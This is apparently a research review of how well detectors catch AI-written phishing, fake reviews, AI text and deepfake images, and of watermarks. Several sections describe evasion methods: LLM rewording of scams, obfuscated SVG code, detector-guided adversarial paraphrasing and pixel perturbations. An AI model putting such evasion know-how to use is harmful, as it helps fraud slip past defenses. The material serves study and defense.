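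After a language model freely rewrote the messages, those that SecureNet missed scored higher on scarcity than those it caught, but were about 15 percentage points less likely to contain explicit urgency words. The rewrites apparently still put pressure on the reader, but without the words that the detector uses to identify it. Mentions of logins or accounts were also 36 to 38 points less common among the messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed.

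The other test kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the language model that wrote the emails. Detection rates changed significantly for every detector. SecureNet caught just 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while XGBoost caught 87.8%. Their MCCs on this group were nearly equal, though, at 0.1962 for SecureNet and 0.1973 for XGBoost, so XGBoost must also have flagged a great deal of harmless mail. SecureNet did much better on phishing written by Llama, with an MCC of 0.6416.

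The requests in the phishing text also varied by language model. Direct instructions to visit a link or page appeared in 37.1% of the phishing written by GPT-5.4 and 83.6% of that written by Gemini. A detector tested on only one model's output may therefore have learned patterns specific to that model.

Both tests show that detection depends heavily on the kind of AI-written text. Neither compared the AI-written messages with human-written versions of the same emails, so they can't show that a message is harder to detect just because an AI wrote it.

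### Detectors that coped

Some detectors have done well on AI-written phishing. Kulal and colleagues tested 15 combinations of features and models on 88 emails, 43 written by ChatGPT and 45 by Llama. They also added steps to correct spelling and separate words run together. One combination caught all 88 emails with these steps, while another caught only 41. The steps improved nine combinations and made six worse, which isn't surprising, since AI-written text contains few spelling errors to correct.

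The perfect score is weak evidence. The sample was so small that a detector that misses 3% of such emails would still catch all 88 about 7% of the time. Kulal and colleagues had also generated about 300 emails and discarded most of them, many because they were poor imitations of phishing, so the remaining ones may have been unusually easy to recognise. Above all, the test contained no legitimate mail, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

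Eskandarian and colleagues used far more data and included legitimate mail. They trained DeBERTa, a language model suited to classification, on real emails. It correctly classified 99.25% of similar emails but only 88.85% of the AI-generated set. After training on both kinds, it reached 98.76% accuracy on a mixture of the two.

Their smallest model unexpectedly failed by raising false alarms. After training on real emails, it caught 96.46% of the AI-written phishing, more than it caught of the older kind, but about 28% of the emails it flagged in that test were harmless. When the researchers trained it only on the AI-generated set, it caught 45.10% of real phishing, so developers can't simply replace old examples with new ones.

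A capable general-purpose model may need no special training to classify rewritten emails. In the experiment by Toth and colleagues, Gemini was up to two percentage points more accurate on the rewritten emails than on the originals, while Qwen was less accurate.

These results suggest that detectors can learn to handle AI-written phishing, given suitable examples. However, none of the three experiments included an attacker who revised the AI-written emails in response to the detector's verdicts, as criminals might. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a toolkit that automates such revision.

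### A phishing attack disguised as business data

On 18 August 2025, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign in which AI had probably helped disguise the code rather than just the message. The emails came from a small business's hijacked account and imitated a file-sharing notice. The attachment was named to look like a PDF but was an SVG file, an image format that can contain scripts.

At a glance, the code seemed to describe a chart of business performance, but the chart was a decoy and was invisible on screen. The file also contained a long string of words such as "revenue", "operations" and "shares", which a script converted back into instructions that sent the browser to a page with a test to prove that the visitor was human. Microsoft blocked the attack before seeing the next step, which it expected to be a fake sign-in page.

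The disguise replaced suspicious-looking code with harmless vocabulary, much as a rewritten email replaces stock phrases. Microsoft analysed the file with its own AI tool, Security Copilot, which classified it as probably written by a language model. The signs were long descriptive names with random endings, needlessly complicated structure, and generic comments in formal business language. Because this assessment came from an AI system, Microsoft says only that the attackers likely used AI.

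The unnatural style helped analysts understand the file, but Microsoft credits other evidence with blocking the campaign. The sender and visible recipient had the same address, while the real targets were in the blind-copy field. The attachment's name didn't match its type, and the link led to a domain already associated with phishing. The website also tracked visitors and collected details about their browsers. Hiding the code made the email more suspicious too, regardless of what the code did.

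All of these signs would have been there even if a person had written the code. Sender authentication may have been less useful, since the emails came from a real account. The case shows that a filter can catch an attack disguised in a way it hasn't seen before, but we can't tell from a company's account of one blocked campaign how many similar ones got through.

### Fake reviews and coordinated posts

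Reviews and social media posts often have no link, attachment or sender domain to check. A restaurant review is fake if the writer never ate there, but it may read just like an honest one. Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 defences, and the one designed for AI-written spam reviews relies on the text alone. Even if it correctly identifies a review as AI-written, a genuine customer may have used AI to write it.

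The accounts can provide better evidence than the text. Suppose 40 accounts praise the same restaurant, each in different words, and no review looks suspicious by itself. If 30 of the accounts opened in the same week and also praised the same four unrelated businesses in other cities, coincidence is unlikely. A platform can look for accounts that repeatedly act at similar times, promote the same targets or connect from the same devices, since rewording the reviews doesn't change these patterns.

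Coordinated political posts are also hard to detect individually, because each may express an ordinary opinion and some may be true. The deception is that one operator is pretending to be many independent people, so a detector has to judge the accounts as a group.

Real people also coordinate, as when fans respond to an announcement within minutes or members of a campaign group post similar messages on the same day. A detector that treats every burst of activity as manipulation will silence some real users, but requiring stronger evidence before acting means the platform will miss more fake groups.

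Operators can also try to evade this kind of detection, but they have to change what their accounts do, for example by posting more slowly, giving each account a longer history or not promoting the same targets with every account. These changes make each account less useful to them. Language models may make such accounts easier to maintain by producing everyday activity for them, in which case platforms would have to rely more on evidence other than text, such as shared devices and payments.

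## How well do AI-text detectors survive rewriting and imitation?

An AI-text detector usually has only the text to examine, and whoever submits it can change every word. By contrast, a phishing filter can check a link or a sender, and a platform can compare the accounts behind a set of reviews. Statistical AI-text detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, while trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing.

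### Measuring how predictable a text is

Language models write by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word). Their text therefore tends to surprise another language model less than human writing does. Perplexity puts a number on this. The detector runs the text through a model, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over all L tokens:

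log perplexity = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

Suppose a model gives the four words of "see you next week" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The phrase's perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. If the last word is instead "eclipse", with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 6.3.

Some detectors also measure variation within the text. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested the commercial detector GPTZero in June 2026, it combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the level of surprise changes from one part of the text to the next. People tend to mix plain and unusual sentences more than language models do. They also vary sentence length more, according to earlier studies cited in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky,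 2025).

Perplexity depends on a text's topic as well as its author. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was predictable given the request, but a detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an unlikely pair. Its log perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and AI texts, so a detector that relied on perplexity would have classified it as human.

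Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related language models:

1. It calculates the text's log perplexity under one model.
2. At every position in the text, it calculates how surprising the other model's predictions are to the first one, and averages the results. This is the log cross-perplexity, which is high when the topic makes the next word hard to guess for any model.
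3. It divides the first number by the second, and classifies the text as AI-written if the ratio is below 0.901.

Human texts average a ratio of about 1, because people's word choices differ from a model's predictions more than two similar models differ from each other. The capybara text scored 0.73, so Binoculars classified it correctly. In tests on news, fiction and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones, without being trained on ChatGPT's output. It is still a common baseline, and *SPADE* (2026) ran it with newer pairs of models.

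Binoculars measures whether a language model could easily have produced a text, which is also true of famous texts that models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars would have flagged three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. They tested only ordinary use, and say they can't guarantee any performance against someone trying to fool the detector.

### Learning from examples and from past mistakes

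Developers usually build a trained classifier by taking a language model that already represents the meaning and style of text and training it further on human and AI texts. OpenAI did this with the model RoBERTa and texts from GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Researchers still use this detector as a baseline, though it's badly out of date. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai are also trained classifiers.

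Like phishing detectors, AI-text classifiers may learn patterns specific to particular models. Hans and colleagues found that Ghostbuster, a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing, couldn't reliably detect text from Meta's LLaMA. Developers therefore have to keep adding text from new models to the training data.

Developers can also train a detector on its own errors, a method called hard-negative mining. They run the detector on a large collection of human writing, add the texts it wrongly flags to the training examples with the label "human", and train it again. Pangram reports that repeating this process pushes its detector's false-positive rate towards zero. The method should work best for the kinds of writing in the collection, and may do little for a dialect or genre that is missing from it.

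### Results on unaltered text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and the old RoBERTa detector on 1,992 human passages written before 2020. The passages came from news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of reviews. Four language models then wrote passages of similar length on the same topics. The table shows the error rates when a score of 0.5 or more counts as AI. The last two columns show which language model's texts each detector missed least and most often.

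| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, lowest | AI passages missed, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% (GPT-4.1) | 2.7% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% (GPT-4.1) | 2.9% (Claude Opus 4) |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 37.3% (Claude Opus 4) |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 1.8% (GPT-4.1) |

RoBERTa missed very little AI-written text because it flagged nearly everything as AI-written. Originality.ai's high miss rate seems to come mostly from novel excerpts, which made up half the test.

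Jabarian and Imas also report much better figures for Originality.ai, which missed no more than 4.5% of AI-written passages for any combination of genre and model. They got these figures by choosing the best threshold for each genre using the test passages themselves. The threshold was 0.0032 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. A teacher or editor can't tune a detector this way because they don't know in advance which texts are AI-written.

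Very short texts were harder to detect, since they give any detector less evidence. Among Gemini-written product reviews of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero missed 13.4% and Pangram missed 1.5%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short texts.

### Imitating a particular writer

Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three commercial products in June 2026 and added a simple form of evasion. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All were published before 2022, so they were almost certainly written without AI. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 297 passages in each of two conditions. In the imitation condition, the model saw five real passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. In the basic condition, it wrote about the same topic from a short request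 alone.

| Detector | Human flagged | Basic AI missed | Imitation missed | Scientific imitation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

All three products caught nearly everything in the basic condition, but they missed style imitations fairly often, especially in scientific writing. In fiction they missed only 1% to 5% of the imitations. The difference may be because scientific prose follows strict conventions, which leave less room for human and AI-written papers to differ. Results also varied by model. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only 4 of Claude's, though groups of 33 are too small for precise comparisons.

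Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a passage "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this as a miss, since AI had written the whole passage. If "Mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram's miss rate on imitations falls from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Which count is more useful depends on whether someone acts only on a clear "AI" verdict or would look into any suspicion. Neither product labeled a human passage "Mixed", so counting that label as a detection added no false positives in this test.

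The zeros for human text should also be read with some caution. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human passages would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of 495. The human passages were by well-known writers, and the detectors' developers may have trained on some of the same public texts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the detectors would treat essays by ordinary students. Epoch AI didn't test paraphrasing tools, manual editing or passages of other lengths.

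### Rewording AI text

Many studies of rewording report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The ROC curve plots the share of AI texts a detector catches against the share of human texts it wrongly flags, as the detection threshold loosens. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

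A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) points out that the measure gives the same weight to thresholds that no one would use because they flag too many human texts. It also doesn't show whether one fixed threshold works for different kinds of text. Some studies therefore report the share of AI texts caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

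In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had a second language model reword AI-written news articles up to five times in a row. The AUROC of DetectGPT, a statistical detector, fell from 0.965 to 0.252, which means it ranked AI text as more human than real human text about three times out of four. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of AI texts caught by OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector fell from 100% to 60%. Human raters judged 89% of the reworded passages good in grammar and quality, but only 70% good at preserving the content. The AI texts came from models that are now very old. The RAID benchmark (2024) collected over six million texts from 11 language models and included paraphrasing among its attacks, but according to Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, it reworded each text only once.

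Rewording AI text doesn't always help it evade detection, because the model that rewords it leaves its own traces. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model lightly reworded ChatGPT's answers from two collections, and every detector tested then separated them from human text at least as well as before. Heavier rewording, which removed typical AI phrasing and added deliberate imperfections, moved many scores close to the threshold but not clearly into the human range.

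Rewording is much more effective when it uses a detector's scores. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary rewording with rewording guided by the scores of the larger RoBERTa detector, and tested the results on that detector and seven others. The table shows the share of AI texts that four of the other seven caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Unaltered | Ordinary rewording | Guided rewording |
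|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |

Guided rewording reduced the share of texts caught by an average of 87.88% across all eight detectors, compared with 30.27% for ordinary rewording. The attack also transferred to detectors not used to guide the rewording, as attacks on image classifiers and PDF detectors do. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all learn similar patterns of human writing, so a text that matches one detector's patterns also matches the others'.

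Those percentages are relative, and some of the detectors were weak to begin with. RADAR, whose developers trained it against a paraphrasing model, caught only an eighth of the unaltered texts at this false-positive rate. Cheng and colleagues didn't test any commercial products. They used a language model rather than people to judge whether the rewording had damaged the text, and it gave 87% of the guided versions a score of 4 or 5 out of 5.

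Jabarian and Imas tested commercial detectors on AI text after running every passage through StealthGPT, a tool sold for making AI text pass as human. Depending on the genre and the language model, GPTZero missed 26% to 77% of the rewritten passages, Originality.ai 2% to 21% and Pangram at most 5%. Two products that performed about equally well on unaltered text can therefore differ widely on rewritten text.

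Some of these rewrites would have been of little use because they added claims that weren't in the original. One news article reported that a bill had failed in the North Dakota Senate, and its rewrite blamed the failure on a court case the article never mentioned. Another rewrite attributed advice about respectful language to a medical council that was also missing from the original. Counting every undetected rewrite as a success therefore overstates how well the tool works, since a student or journalist who used one of these texts would be submitting unsupported claims.

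Combining several detectors helps, but only to a limited extent. Shportko and Verbitsky built a detector from Binoculars, a newly trained RoBERTa classifier and five simple measures of style, such as word length and punctuation. They then used a commercial tool to reword 201 AI texts and mixed these with 201 human texts.

| Detector | F1 score before | F1 score after |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
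| RoBERTa classifier | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Style measures | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| All three | 0.806 | 0.672 |

The combination was the most accurate before rewording, but afterwards it was hardly better than the style measures alone. Binoculars lost the most, which makes sense for a method that depends on exact word choice. Shportko and Verbitsky describe the RoBERTa classifier as almost unaffected, but its score fell by 0.10 in their own figures. The "before" scores seem to come from a much larger set of texts, so some of the decline may be due to the different mix.

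### Rewording a person's text

A student who asks a language model to reword an AI-written essay is hiding its origin. Another student may write an essay and ask a language model to improve the English. Both hand in text that an AI worded, but only the first student's essay was originally written by an AI.

Zha and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate these cases. They started with 16,233 human texts and created four other types: text written by a language model, human text reworded by people, human text reworded by a language model, and AI text reworded by a language model one or three times. They then tested how well eleven detectors could distinguish between several pairs of types. RADAR did best on most pairs.

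| RADAR's task | AUROC, comparing two texts | AUROC, one text at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Human text or AI text | 0.910 | 0.793 |
| Human text or AI text reworded three times | 0.909 | 0.797 |
| Reworded by a person or by AI, human original | 0.728 | 0.648 |
| Reworded by AI, human or AI original | 0.748 | 0.633 |

Repeated rewording hardly affected RADAR's ability to tell AI text from untouched human text. RADAR did much worse at identifying whether the original author was human when a language model had reworded both the human and AI texts. Detectors are therefore little help in determining whose ideas an essay contains once an AI has reworded it.

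Even the better results aren't good enough to justify accusing anyone of using AI. With an AUROC of 0.909, RADAR caught only 14% of the reworded AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Most other detectors performed close to chance on every task. Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.579 when judging plain AI texts one at a time. The texts were mostly single sentences, which are harder to judge than a whole essay. The benchmark included no commercial detectors.

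### A limit on every detector

If AI text became statistically identical to human text, no detector could tell them apart. Sadasivan and colleagues worked out how the limit on detection changes as the two get closer. They measured closeness by total variation distance (TV), which *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if human and AI writing have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

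The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of AI texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV:

share of AI texts caught ≤ share of human texts flagged + TV

The share caught can't exceed 1 either. The area under the highest ROC curve that these two limits allow gives the bound on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.875. If TV is 0.2, it is 0.68. The limit is stricter when false accusations must be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 21% of AI texts when TV is 0.2, and catching 90% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

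The formula is proven for any two sources of text, but it implies that detection will fail only if better language models produce text closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues found support for this assumption in a small artificial language and in a simplified comparison of four sizes of GPT-2. They acknowledge that no one can directly measure the true distance between model and human text, because there are far too many possible texts.

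The same formula can be used to estimate a minimum TV distance from test results. Pangram caught all of Epoch AI's basic AI passages and flagged none of the human ones, so TV must have been close to 1, although the models were far more capable than GPT-2. Developers train today's chatbots to give helpful answers, not just to copy human writing, which may be why their ordinary style remains recognisable. Pangram's results imply a TV of at least about 0.9 for imitations, and at least about 0.5 for Gemini's scientific imitations. These estimates are rough because the samples were small, and a better detector might show that the real distances are larger. Still, they suggest that how people use a model can affect TV more than how advanced the model is.

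### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from the same source, because small differences add up. Suppose some feature of style appears in 60% of an AI's posts and 50% of a person's. One post is almost no evidence of who wrote it. In 400 posts, the feature should appear about 240 times if the writer is an AI and about 200 times if the writer is a person. A cut-off at 220 would misclassify each kind of writer only about 2% of the time.

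In general, the distance between two collections of n texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the two sources are identical. To reach an AUROC of ε when the distance for a single text is δ, the best possible detector needs a number of texts on the order of:

n ≈ (1/δ²) × log(1 / (1 − ε))

If AI writing gets twice as close to human writing, a detector needs about four times as many texts to tell the two apart. This shows how the number of texts grows, but doesn't give the exact number needed.

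The basic version of this result assumes that the texts are independent and all come from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for texts that depend on each other, such as the sentences of one essay, which share a topic and an author. The best possible detector has to know the true probability of every text under both sources, which real detectors can only estimate.

The two results are compatible because one limits what a detector can learn from a given amount of text, and the other shows that this limit rises with more text. How much each matters depends on how much text is available. A platform that suspects an account of being a bot may have thousands of its posts, while a teacher often has one essay. Comparing that essay with the student's earlier work only helps if the student wrote the earlier work without AI. An account that mixes human and AI posts also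 breaks the assumption that all the text comes from a single source.

### False accusations

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 are AI-written, with a detector that flags 0.7% of human texts and catches 97% of AI ones. It correctly flags 485 essays and wrongly flags about 67, so about one in eight flagged essays is human-written. If the students who used AI learn to reword their essays and the detector catches only half of them, it correctly flags 250 and still wrongly flags about 67, so about one in five is human-written. Evasion therefore makes the detector's accusations less reliable, even though the number of honest students it flags stays the same.

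Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions decide on the highest false-positive rate they will accept, then set the threshold to match. With the limit at 0.5%, Pangram missed no more than 0.4% of the AI passages from any model, while Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero could meet the limit only by flagging nothing, apparently because the few human passages it misclassified scored as high as AI text, so no threshold could separate them. Jabarian and Imas derived these thresholds from the test passages, so an institution would have to check them on its own kind of text.

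The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair involves people writing in a second language. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. A likely reason is that learners use common words and simple sentences, which have low perplexity.

This doesn't seem to be true of every detector. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays from a website where learners of English ask for help with their writing. It correctly classified 99.67% of them as human, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar. That result comes from one website and one detector, which Hans and colleagues developed themselves. The figures from 2023 are too old to describe current products, but nothing equally specific has replaced them. Neither Epoch AI nor Jabarian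 and Imas report separate results for non-native writers, so their low false-positive rates don't show that the problem is gone.

Non-native writers also have good reason to ask a language model to correct their English. A detector may then correctly identify the wording as AI-generated, leading to a false accusation that the student didn't do the work. Partly for this reason, Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict limit on false positives in education, which makes a detector less likely to flag text that AI has only corrected.

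Some accusations have rested on even weaker evidence. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a 2023 news report about a professor who withheld students' grades because ChatGPT had identified their papers as AI-written. Zha and colleagues tested seven general-purpose language models as detectors. The best AUROC for distinguishing individual human texts from AI-written ones was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

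Someone can also cause a false positive on purpose. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a detector that stores everything a language model has written and searches this record for texts similar in meaning to the one being checked. If a dishonest teacher asked the model to reword a student's essay, the record would contain a close match, and the detector would flag the student's original. This worked every time in their experiment. They also found that adding a short, suspicious-looking passage to a human text could get the whole text flagged, which might happen when several people write a document together.

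## Do image detectors and watermarks hold up better?

An image detector has many more places to look for traces of AI than a text detector, because a one-megapixel colour photograph consists of three million numbers, while an essay might have 1,000 words. But an attacker also has more numbers to change, and the effects of many small changes on the detector's result add up. With watermarking, the generator adds a hidden signal to its output, and a matching detector looks for that signal rather than for accidental traces.

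### What the detectors look for

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, divide the clues detectors use into high-level and low-level ones. High-level clues are inconsistencies that a person could in principle notice, such as odd blinking or gestures that don't fit the speaker. Low-level clues are traces in the pixels, usually too faint to see. For example, many generators create a small image and then enlarge it, which can leave a regular pattern in the fine detail. Software can find this pattern by splitting the image into frequencies, which separates gradual changes, such as a sky getting lighter, from changes between neighbouring pixels.

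Audio detectors search for similar traces in the sound wave or in its frequencies over time. Video detectors can also compare successive frames or check whether the mouth movements match the speech.

A fake image may lose its low-level traces even if nobody tries to hide them, because online platforms often compress and resize images. JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. *DailyBench* (2026) tested detectors on images from recent generators and found that compression suppressed the high-frequency traces detectors commonly use, and that blurring hurt detectors that rely on texture.

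*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measured how compression affects detection. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of real photographs accepted. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% |
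| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% |

CuRe's performance barely dropped, so a detector doesn't have to depend on fragile detail. However, CuRe's own developers ran this test and altered the images in only one way at a time, while a picture that people share repeatedly may go through several rounds of compression and resizing.

*TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on AI-made posters and screenshots, and JPEG compression hurt the best detector more than the other image changes tested. All the AI images were PNG files, while some of the real ones were JPEGs, so the detector may have partly learned to tell the two formats apart.

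### Surviving compression but not an attack

Carlini and Farid mainly attacked a detector that seemed unusually robust. Its developers trained it on images from one generator, but it also recognised images from ten others. Its AUROC was 0.97 and stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring.

Deliberate changes were far more effective. Carlini and Farid, who had full knowledge of the detector, changed pixel values by at most 1 step out of 255, too little for anyone to notice. Changing 1% of the pixels made the detector accept half of the fakes as real, and changing 4% made it accept about 90%. When they could change every pixel, the AUROC fell to 0.0005, meaning the detector almost always rated an altered fake as more genuine than a real photograph.

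They also attacked the detector without any access to it, by designing the attack on a simpler substitute with an error rate about three times as high. This still lowered the original detector's AUROC to 0.22. They could also make real photographs look fake, but this took more changes. They had to alter nearly 7% of the pixels to fool the detector half the time.

These detectors and generators are long out of date. *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) reports that later researchers extended the attacks to other detectors, but not to the more modern ones of that time.

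### Fakes found online

Detectors can fail badly on fakes that nobody designed to fool them. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The researchers labelled the material using original sources, fact-checkers' reports and visible or audible signs of manipulation. They then tested three open-source detectors for each type of media and compared the results with the detectors' performance on the data their developers had used. The first two columns below are averages calculated from their figures for the three detectors.

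| Material | AUROC, developers' test data | AUROC, found online | Best open-source detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that detector scores fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their published scores imply a fall of about 41% for video. A drop this large leaves a nearly perfect detector hardly better than guessing.

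Retraining on 60% of the new material helped a lot with video and audio, which suggests that outdated training data caused much of the problem. Two video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from newer generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Retraining cut the gap to 5.4%. But even retrained audio detectors missed many more fakes with background music, which people who make deepfakes often add.

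The collection is probably harder to classify than typical online material, since people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. The audio results may overstate how well the commercial products perform, because the researchers used commercial detectors as supporting evidence for some labels.

### The newest test

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. It counted an image as AI-made only with specific evidence, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The detectors were ordinary image classifiers, language models specially trained to examine images for signs of AI, and general-purpose language models that accept images.

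| Detectors | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 image classifiers, average | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| 6 specialist language models, average | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| 8 general-purpose models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of all 24 | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

One image classifier averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight older collections but only 60.6% on this one. A different threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell for all ten classifiers. At least three quarters of the 24 detectors missed the same 222 AI images, so a majority vote among them would have missed those too.

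The general-purpose models did better partly because they used evidence outside the picture. In 126 cases, Yu and colleagues had both the post as it appeared online and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping raised the image classifiers' detection rate for fakes by 5 percentage points on average, but lowered the general-purpose models' rate by 12.8 points. In one case, GPT-5.6 rejected a post about a train because of its Sora watermark, then accepted the cropped picture as plausible news footage. The models also used knowledge of events. For example, Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Some models may also have seen these fakes, or articles exposing them, during training.

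Small edits were the hardest to detect. AI had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph that someone submitted as proof of clearing a fire hazard. No detector both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. Most detectors accepted both versions in 17 of 20 such pairs.

These figures are miss rates, not evasion rates, because most people who made the images probably weren't trying to fool a detector. The miss rate for circulating fakes could be higher, since the collection can't include fakes that nobody has exposed.

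### A watermark in text

The best-known text watermark comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023). It works as follows:

1. Before the model chooses each word, a secret key and the preceding word determine a random-looking part of the vocabulary, called the green list.
2. The software makes the green words slightly more likely, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.
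3. To check a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green words. It doesn't need the language model.

Someone who writes without the key will hit green words only by chance. If the green list is a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of T words should contain about γT of them. The detector measures how far the actual number, G, exceeds this:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

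The denominator is how much the number of green words typically varies by chance. Suppose γ is 0.25 and the text has 200 words. An unmarked text should contain about 50 green words, give or take 6. If a text contains 100, z is about 8.2, and the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in a trillion. If someone rewrites the text and only 62 green words remain, z is about 2.0. Around 3% of human texts would score at least that high, so the result is too weak to justify an accusation.

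Rewriting weakens the watermark quickly because each word helps determine the green list for the next one, so replacing one word can turn two green words into ordinary ones. Detection improves with longer text, as it does without a watermark. If the rewritten text kept the same 31% share of green words, z would reach 4 at about 830 words, a score that only about one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach by chance.

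Unlike detectors that measure how predictable a text is, the test should be no more likely to wrongly flag simple English than other writing, because its false-positive rate follows from the random lists. The calculation of that rate assumes that the words are independent, so the detector has to avoid counting a repeated phrase more than once. The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or a list of dates.

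### SynthID and image watermarks

Google's SynthID works on the same principle. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the text version. The model proposes several candidates for the next word, and a secret key gives each candidate a random-looking score of 0 or 1 in each of many knockout rounds. The higher score wins, so the winning words have more 1s than chance would produce.

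The z-test applies with γ = 0.5 and T as the number of scores instead of words. With 30 rounds, a 200-word text has 6,000 scores, and about 3,000 should be 1 if the text is unmarked. If 3,180 are 1, z is about 4.6. This calculation is simplified, since later rounds provide less evidence and a good detector gives them less weight.

Many image watermarks use one neural network to hide a string of bits in tiny changes to the pixels and another to read them back. SynthID for images also uses two networks, which are trained together. An unmarked image should match about half of the expected bits by chance. With 100 bits, 95 matches give a z-score of 9, while 58 matches after heavy editing give only 1.6.

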